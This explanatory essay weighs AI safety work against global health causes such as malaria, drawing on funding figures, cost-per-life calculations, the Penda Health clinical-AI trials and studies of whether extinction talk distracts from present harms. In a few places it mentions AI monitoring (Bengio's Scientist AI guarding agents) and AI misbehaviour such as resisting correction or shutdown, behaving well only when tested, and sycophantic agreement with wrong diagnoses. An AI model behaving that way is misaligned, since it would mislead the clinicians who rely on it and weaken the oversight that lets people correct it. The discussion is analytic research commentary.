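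The best objection to the third premise is that it is becoming outdated. Silva found that safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, which is roughly 35 papers in the first year and 1,290 in the last. Safety papers now outnumber ethics papers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the entire 2025 headcount, though not all of them will find or want jobs in the field.

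### How much money the field has

Funding has grown even faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money is counted more than once. The 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of these grants. The totals exclude most of what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

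More than half of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

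The world spends $300 billion a year on global health, some 160 times what these donors expect to give in 2026. Climate finance, most of it investment in things like power plants and vehicles, exceeds $1 trillion a year. AI safety is still very neglected by this measure, though the $300 billion includes public spending, while Manifund counts mostly donations. AI safety looks much less neglected compared with GiveWell, another source of donations, which expects to make a little over $1 billion in grants in 2026.

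Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. TNW reports a projection that fortunes made from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be about twice the 2026 total. Funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices.

People who put AI risk first can reply that the field no longer lacks money. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the case for donating to AI safety has weakened, but the case for working on it may have strengthened, since an organisation can't spend a grant well without someone to do the research.

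### Whether time is short

Coefficient Giving offers two reasons to act quickly. First, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects AI to transform society sooner than they previously did, potentially within a few years, because of rapid progress, agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue. Second, organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than the same amount in two years.

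These grounds are weaker than they may seem. Rising revenue shows that people want to buy AI, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is close to becoming uncontrollable. Malaria is urgent too, because work done next year cannot save a child who dies this year. If dangerous systems are two or three years away, a student who needs five years of training will finish too late to help, so very short timelines strengthen the case mainly for people who already have the skills.

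Coefficient Giving responds that most of its AI work would be worth doing even if progress were slower. One of its teams focuses on the next few years, while its other AI teams allow for a range of dates. That makes the fourth premise less important than the others. A longer wait would give researchers more time to find solutions, but it would also give donors more reason to fight malaria first and return to AI later.

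### Whether the work lowers the risk

The fifth premise has the least evidence because safety researchers get little feedback on whether they have lowered the risk. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measures. A model that scores better on these measures may still fail when people use it in ways the researchers didn't expect.

Some of the people who worry most about AI are also pessimistic about technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, argues that any superintelligence made with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction, as Roytburg and Miller summarise his view. If he is right, researchers could help mainly by persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Technical research also doesn't help if companies racing each other decline to use the techniques it produces.

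Shulman and Thornley reply with a thought experiment about a large set of worlds that differ only in the things we are uncertain about, such as how hard AI is to control. They claim that a broad programme against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. That is a small fraction, and the claim seems plausible, but the thought experiment only illustrates it. They acknowledge that they don't have space for a full defence.

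### Bengio's change of direction

Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the 2019 paper on machine learning and climate change, decided that the work was worth doing. In May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denied saying this and explained that for most of his career, AI was so far from human abilities that he didn't think about how people might misuse his results. He now thinks he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore this, and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

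ChatGPT prompted the change. He told TIME in 2023 that it was very hard psychologically to realise that work he had expected to benefit humanity "may actually be catastrophic". It took him all winter and much of the spring to start coming to terms with how quickly AI might surpass people. He did not claim to know that AI would end in disaster. He thought scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers also have to take precautions while they are uncertain.

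His research also changed. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposed building AI that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. This "Scientist AI" could watch over agents and block dangerous actions. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, and its system would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definite answer, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

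Bengio, one of the people who best understand how AI models learn, considered the danger serious enough to change his own work. Scientist AI may still fail. He told The Guardian in 2025 that an AI guard must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, so LawZero would have to keep up with the largest companies.

### A calculation for people now alive

The following calculation is illustrative. It counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

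1. There are about 8.2 billion people. A 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone means 82 million expected deaths.
2. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work cuts that risk by a hundredth, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.
3. That saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each.

GiveWell's best programmes save a life for about $3,500 to $5,500, so on these numbers AI safety saves more expected lives per dollar. But if the risk is 0.01 percent, the same $1 billion saves only 8,200 expected lives, at about $122,000 each, and malaria medicine saves far more lives per dollar.

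Population is the only measured input. The risk is a guess, and the size of the reduction is far more speculative, because no study links spending on AI safety to the probability of a catastrophe. The table shows the cost per expected life saved under different guesses.

| Risk of catastrophe | $1 billion cuts it by a hundredth | $1 billion cuts it by a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,220 | $12,200 |
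| 0.1% | $12,200 | $122,000 |
| 0.01% | $122,000 | $1.22 million |

If AI safety work cuts the risk from AI by a hundredth, that risk has to be about 0.3 percent for the work to be as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life for $4,000. If the work cuts the risk by a thousandth, the risk has to be about 3 percent. Both figures are lower than the median researcher's estimate of 5 or 10 percent, but many sceptics would put the risk lower still.

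The calculation's simplifications mostly favour AI safety. It assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, but researchers' estimates also include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. If the risk is spread over a century, many people alive today will die of other causes before the catastrophe happens. Most of the people GiveWell's charities save are young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Returns also diminish, so a calculation for the whole field may overstate what a donation made in 2026 would achieve.

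### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if there is one chance in a billion that he isn't, giving him your wallet would save 1,000 lives in expectation. If you become more doubtful, he can promise to save more lives. Something is wrong with this way of multiplying if it means you should hand over your wallet, and critics suspect the same mistake in arguments about AI.

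Counting only people now alive partly answers this objection. The harm can't exceed 8.2 billion deaths, so malaria medicine is the better choice if the probability is low enough, as in the last row of the table. A 1 percent risk also isn't tiny by ordinary standards, since people buy insurance against less likely disasters. The objection is much stronger against arguments that count trillions of people who might live in the future, because then almost any probability is large enough to justify giving AI risk priority.

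But the worry also applies to a single career. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 5,000 years of work. On the most optimistic numbers in the table, each year of her work lowers the risk by one in 50 million. That saves 164 lives in expectation, but she will almost certainly save nobody. An engineer who gives $40,000 a year to malaria programmes can expect to save about ten lives a year, and can be fairly confident of saving several.

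One reply is that a researcher is part of a group, which is much more likely to make a difference than she is alone. People vote for the same reason. That seems right if the group does reduce the risk, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone knows how votes decide an election. People can reasonably disagree about how much certainty is worth. Someone who wants to be confident of helping has a good reason to choose malaria, even if she accepts every number in the calculation.

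### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley think that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to future generations. They combine Ord's estimates of the risk over a century from AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and nuclear war (5 percent) into a total of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. On these figures, the average American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

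They then apply the test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution:

1. A broad programme against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the programme saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
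3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing a death is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, that is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost, even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. When the working paper came out in 2024, Shulman was an adviser to the largest funder in the field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

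They also explain why they don't rely on longtermism. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for even a minute reduction in that risk. It might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not tolerate that, so a democratic government can't use the argument to set policy. Some longtermists reply that, on many other moral views, it is also especially terrible for one generation to end humanity, and that cost-benefit tests may persuade civil servants but rarely move voters.

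The cost-benefit argument succeeds if its estimate of the reduction in risk is anywhere near right. But it shows only that the US government should spend more on preventing catastrophes, which is easier to defend than the claim that AI safety should come before malaria. At $400 billion for 181,500 lives, the programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. That is cheap by the standards of American agencies, but hundreds of times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. Counting all 5 billion deaths, not just American ones, lowers the cost to about $80,000 per life, still well above that of saving a life with malaria medicine.

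AI safety might be one of the more cost-effective parts of the programme, as it accounts for at most $10 billion of the total cost. If it produced half of the 0.1-point reduction, it would save a life for about $4,000, almost the same as malaria medicine does. If it produced a tenth, it would save a life for about $20,000. Shulman and Thornley estimate only the effect of the whole programme, so a researcher choosing between AI safety and malaria has to guess how much of that effect comes from AI safety.

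## The case that safety work and beneficial applications support each other

People who hold the third position think the choice between AI safety and humanitarian work is partly a false one. They make four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that unreliable systems are useless in places like clinics and disaster zones. The second is that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. The third is that the same methods make AI reliable in everyday use and help prevent catastrophes. The fourth is that applied projects expose failures that safety researchers need to see.

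### Reliability and trust

Pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya send about 15,000 questions a day to PROMPTS, a free text-message service from Jacaranda Health. An AI program reads the messages and flags about 7 percent as possibly urgent, according to WVIA's *To prevent deaths in childbirth, Kenyan moms turn to an AI* (2026). Those messages go straight to a nurse, who can phone the woman. Nurses couldn't keep up if the program flagged half of all messages, and someone could die if it missed a description of heavy bleeding. A rescue team that uses an AI map to decide which flooded village to reach first runs the same risk.

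The service is only worth having if the sorting is reliable. But Jacaranda made it reliable by giving the AI a narrow task and leaving the dangerous cases to people, so clinics don't always have to wait for better AI.

Trust is harder to assess, because patients and staff can trust different things. Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, use AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes for mistakes using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Before a 2025 trial, research assistants told patients that AI would assist the clinician. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients, or 3 percent, declined to take part. Some of those may have objected to the follow-up calls rather than the AI. Patients never dealt with the AI directly, which probably made it easier to accept.

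At Penda, the staff's lack of trust limited the benefits more than the public's did. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. With the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, they had to press a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

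### Shared methods and shared failures

People who make this case usually have in mind robustness (working properly in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (seeing how a model reaches its answer), monitoring and measured uncertainty. Measured uncertainty is a good test of whether the same method helps both safety and applications. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. A clinician needs good calibration to know when to seek a second opinion, and the AI guard that Yoshua Bengio wants to build needs it to block an agent's actions at the right times.

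AI Consult gives a crude version of this, with green, yellow and red signals. Doctors who later reviewed the notes found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits where the last signal was red, 35 percent where it was yellow and 21 percent where it was green. The colours were informative, but an officer couldn't safely take green to mean "correct". For the choice of medical tests, the colours were nearly useless, with errors in about 30 percent of visits whatever the signal. A model that is pleasant to talk to isn't automatically well calibrated, either. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that calibration errors were 11.5 percent larger on average in chat models than in the base models, which lack the extra training for conversation.

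Penda's experience also supports the claim about hidden failures. Early on, its quality team checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice from the AI. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases is less than one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers almost certainly applied different standards.

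The model also invented or garbled content in 3.4 percent of cases, mostly by misreading abbreviations and drug names. A standard medical exam probably wouldn't reveal these errors, because it doesn't use a Nairobi clinic's shorthand. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues make a similar criticism of existing tests in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, and they wrote 5,609 clinical questions to replace them.

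Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, although clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all cases. More trust in the AI would have made this worse. The finding also matters outside clinics, because many plans for controlling powerful AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes.

### The 2025 study at Penda Health

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background, and officers still made every decision. Whenever an officer finished a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o checked it and returned a green tick, a yellow bell the officer could open, or a red pop-up the officer had to acknowledge.

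From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 officers had it and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in their breakdown add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI.

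| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Chance could explain the first-month results for diagnosis and treatment, but not the later ones. From March, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13 percent reduction, this implies the doctors who rated the visits found treatment errors in roughly 57 percent of those without AI and 49 percent of those with it. By the panel's standards, care was still poor even with the tool. The ratings were unreliable, though, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

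The difference between the columns is the best evidence that results depend on careful deployment. At first, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the model ran but officers couldn't see its warnings. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the software was often too slow, which nobody had noticed in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 percent in the comparison group.

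But Penda gave that coaching to the officers who had AI, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attention. The study can't separate that effect from those of GPT-4o and the faster software.

OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its authors, chose the doctors who did the rating and took part in the analysis. The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients gave no answer. A later Devex opinion piece, *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, warned against celebrating too early.

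### The randomised trial that followed

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 103 officers at 16 clinics treated 9,691 patients. About half of the officers had AI Consult, and they received no extra incentives to use it.

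The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

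WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjusting is reasonable because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. But a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

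The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some officers in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. That would have made the groups more alike.

A panel of six family physicians rated the notes and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI. The trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

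The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as safe or mostly safe in 92 percent of cases and as unsafe to some degree in 4 percent. Officers fully followed the advice only a fifth of the time, and the panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72 percent of cases. This evidence suggests that Penda most needed a way to get officers to act on good advice. Quick software, sensible thresholds for warnings and patient coaching of officers can help, but few people would call them AI safety research.

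### Attempts to join the two camps

Scholars have tried for years to unite people who worry about present harms with people who worry about catastrophes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the division is a mistake, because the problems are connected and the rules governments make for current systems will shape how they handle later ones.

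Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused confusion. They separated four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The usual labels don't fit someone who worries about extreme, lasting effects from systems that already exist. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) considers the possibility of such effects, and its topics include surveillance, social media recommendations and cyberwarfare.

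Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more practical proposal in 2021. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same action for different reasons. For example, someone worried about fraud and someone worried about extinction can both vote for a law requiring independent tests of AI models. That may help explain why support for independent safety standards was so high in Quinnipiac's poll. The approach works well for laws, but it helps much less with budgets and careers, because people's reasons determine where the next dollar or year should go.

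*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda focused on extinction risk, claims that many principles for preventing an existential catastrophe have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, grouped by the kind of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a routine problem in any clinic. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems resisting correction, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering done for aircraft and medicines. They think presenting it as a project about extinction drives away researchers who doubt that risk and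 creates resistance to useful safeguards.

Their method favours that conclusion. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and robustness is an old subject in ordinary machine learning. They also acknowledge that they mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Because they excluded papers about one narrow application, their review can't show how often safety research has helped a clinic, for example. It does show that much of the research called "safety" is useful to people who have no opinion about extinction risk.

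### Speeding up protection relative to danger

Differential technology development is another way to combine the two aims. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in the early 2000s. It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, because the order in which they arrive can matter more than when each one arrives.

Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses will arrive in 2030 and a reliable defence in 2033, leaving the world exposed for three years. If researchers speed up both by a year, the exposure still lasts three years but starts a year sooner. If they speed up only the defence, by two years, the exposure falls to one year.

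By this test, the best projects are beneficial applications that also protect against catastrophe. A system that detects unusual outbreaks early would help against both ordinary influenza and an engineered virus. AI Consult is closer to neutral. It adds instructions to an existing model without making that model more capable, so it probably does little to hasten dangerous AI or defend against it.

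Ren and colleagues apply the same standard to research on AI models. They count work as safety progress only if it improves a model's safety more than its other properties. Research that makes models better at everything doesn't qualify, even if the better models make fewer mistakes in a clinic. Predicting whether a project will meet this standard is difficult, and competition in the industry makes it hard for anyone to slow dangerous development.

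### What AI companies promise

AI companies have strong reasons to say that safety and benefits go together. Anthropic, for example, sells AI and presents itself as careful. Its head, Dario Amodei, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, with large gains for health and possibly for poor countries. He said he usually talks about risks because they are what stands between humanity and that future. On this view, the benefits depend on safety research, which becomes more valuable as the potential benefits grow.

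In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and curing disease and to AI resilience, meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. The sum is far larger than the budgets of other funders in the field. But it is only a pledge, and Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, 1 percent of the total. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it can give more if the company it oversees grows.

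OpenAI wrote in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), its account of the Penda study, that model performance was no longer the limiting factor and that slow adoption was holding back the benefits. If that is true of primary care in Nairobi, patients there have little to gain from a faster race towards more powerful AI. The case for speed is stronger in drug discovery, where a more capable model might find something that present ones can't.

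### Capability work under a safety label

If safety research merely makes models more capable, the third position has a serious problem, because companies would do the work anyway to sell better products. Ren and colleagues tested this on models available in 2024. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of general ability that included mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions. Then they checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

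| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving the answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| Matching stated confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting tricks people write to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

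For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety tests were highly correlated with capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They think it happens because companies want to look responsible, applicants want grants, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. The temptation to do it has probably grown with funding. Because of safetywashing, the field may also have grown less than the rising number of safety papers suggests.

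Patients benefit when a model has fewer misconceptions, but the results suggest that an extra safety researcher adds little on this and the other highly correlated properties, since those problems shrink as models improve. The problems in the lower half of the table don't follow this pattern, and some of them matter to clinics. A model that tends to agree with its user will approve an officer's wrong diagnosis, and the more capable models in this sample showed this tendency more. So the claim about shared methods is strongest for calibration, resistance to manipulation and willingness to disagree. The models tested are now two years old, however, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern.

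### Where the two kinds of work separate

The last row of the table shows a conflict between beneficial applications and safety. Models that know more medicine and chemistry also tend to know more that would help someone make a weapon. A team that trains a more capable model for doctors may therefore add to the need for safety research without contributing to it, and may increase a catastrophic risk unless someone else works on removing or guarding that knowledge.

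Some safety problems have no near-term application. AI Consult can't resist being switched off, and Penda has no reason to ask whether it behaves well only while people are testing it. Both problems are central for people who fear losing control of far more capable systems, but no clinic will pay to solve them, and applied projects like Penda's will rarely produce the relevant failures. People who put AI risk first can reasonably say that these problems are the most neglected part of the field, and that a programme built around shared benefits would leave them out.

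Much of the work behind a good health service, such as writing a version of PROMPTS that understands Hausa or hiring the nurses who answer urgent messages, has nothing to do with AI safety.

Even where safety work and beneficial applications support each other, a person can spend any given hour on only one of them. A hospital needs both surgeons and anaesthetists, and each makes the other more valuable, but a medical student still has to train as one or the other.

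## Whether attention and money for AI risk are taken from other causes

An hour spent on AI safety can't also go to malaria, but some people worrying about AI doesn't necessarily mean the world does less about malaria. Critics of the focus on catastrophe have complained for years that it distracts people from problems already causing harm.

### What the complaint claims

*Nature* published the best-known version of this argument in an editorial in June 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* had already argued that worrying about distant, speculative dangers fails the planet and the people AI is harming now. According to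 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

These critics mostly compare one kind of AI harm with another. Even "the planet" in the Oxford article refers to the water, hardware and energy that computing uses. Dylan Matthews made a different complaint in 2015, that AI was crowding out global poverty. In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics with a similar complaint, that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Someone choosing between AI safety and malaria needs to know whether Matthews's complaint is true, and evidence that one AI harm takes attention from another doesn't establish that.

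Both complaints are claims about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the first into steps. For example, talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment in AI, which supposedly draws effort away from present harms. The paper examines whether each supposed effect occurs, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. It offers a simpler explanation for the investment: ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made others worry about extinction.

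Concern about AI catastrophe could displace other problems from people's worries, public debate or budgets. Displacement is least likely for worries, because a person can worry about one more problem without worrying less about the others. But newspapers have limited front-page space, and money a foundation spends on AI risk can't also go to another cause.

### Worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential danger. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had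 rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question probably mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2 and asked all three questions in Study 3. The table shows how much the ratings differed between people who read about existential danger and the control group.

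| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few results would probably look significant by chance.

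The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce this fall. Its estimate and p-value imply a plausible range from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so if reading a few headlines about extinction does make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

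Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears of distraction may be exaggerated. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Her more cautious claim fits the evidence better, because participants saw five headlines, a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm as serious without giving anything up.

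The experiments provide even less evidence about other causes, because participants compared AI's harms with one another, not with poverty or climate change. The article lists "importance of other societal issues" among its 19 outcomes but reports no result for it. The data are public, so another researcher could check that outcome.

Research on climate change bears more directly on whether concern about one threat reduces concern about others. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which *Unveiling the global nexus* attributes to Weber, people have a limited capacity for worry, so more fear of one threat leaves less for others. The rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts that worry spreads, so someone frightened by one danger becomes more worried about others.

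COVID-19 was a severe test of whether a new worry displaces older ones or spreads to them. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents saw climate change as a bigger threat than the virus. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people whom the pandemic affected more emotionally also rated climate risks higher. That fits the idea that worry spreads, but it could also mean that some people worry more about everything.

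However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, cites some evidence that people worried less about climate change during the pandemic, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it. It calls the evidence mixed for a "finite pool of worry", the idea that worrying more about one problem makes people worry less about others. People may set a problem aside without ceasing to care about it, which would reconcile these findings. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes how people under acute threat deliberately give long-running hazards a lower priority for a while.

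The pandemic closed schools and killed people's relatives, so it was a far greater shock than any warning about AI. If it hardly reduced concern about climate change in Britain, warnings about AI are unlikely to reduce it much. The decline in discussion of climate change gives more support to the complaint that AI risk takes attention from other causes, because it suggests that public attention can shift even when concern doesn't.

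### Public attention

*Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction risk from AI came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament in 2023, before Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Time at such meetings is limited, so discussing extinction can take time from other topics. At an AI summit, those topics would more likely have been bias or fraud than malaria.

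The same reasoning applies to newspapers. Suppose one has a technology reporter and a health reporter. If the technology reporter writes about extinction from AI, she probably drops a story about biased hiring software, while her colleague's story about malaria runs as planned. AI news competes with everything else only when it takes over the front page. So attention to AI catastrophe is likely to displace other AI stories first, and coverage of other causes much less.

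Some scholars think attention to AI risk draws attention away from other AI harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The paper treats the question as open because the Zurich experiments tested individuals, not the institutions that set agendas, fund research and write rules.

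*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* is more doubtful. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent. It also notes that AI companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. A company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction would presumably say less about those harms.

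Attention can also spread from one AI risk to another. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued in August 2023 that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. If fear of a catastrophe leads a legislator to vote for independent testing of AI, people who worry about fraud may also benefit.

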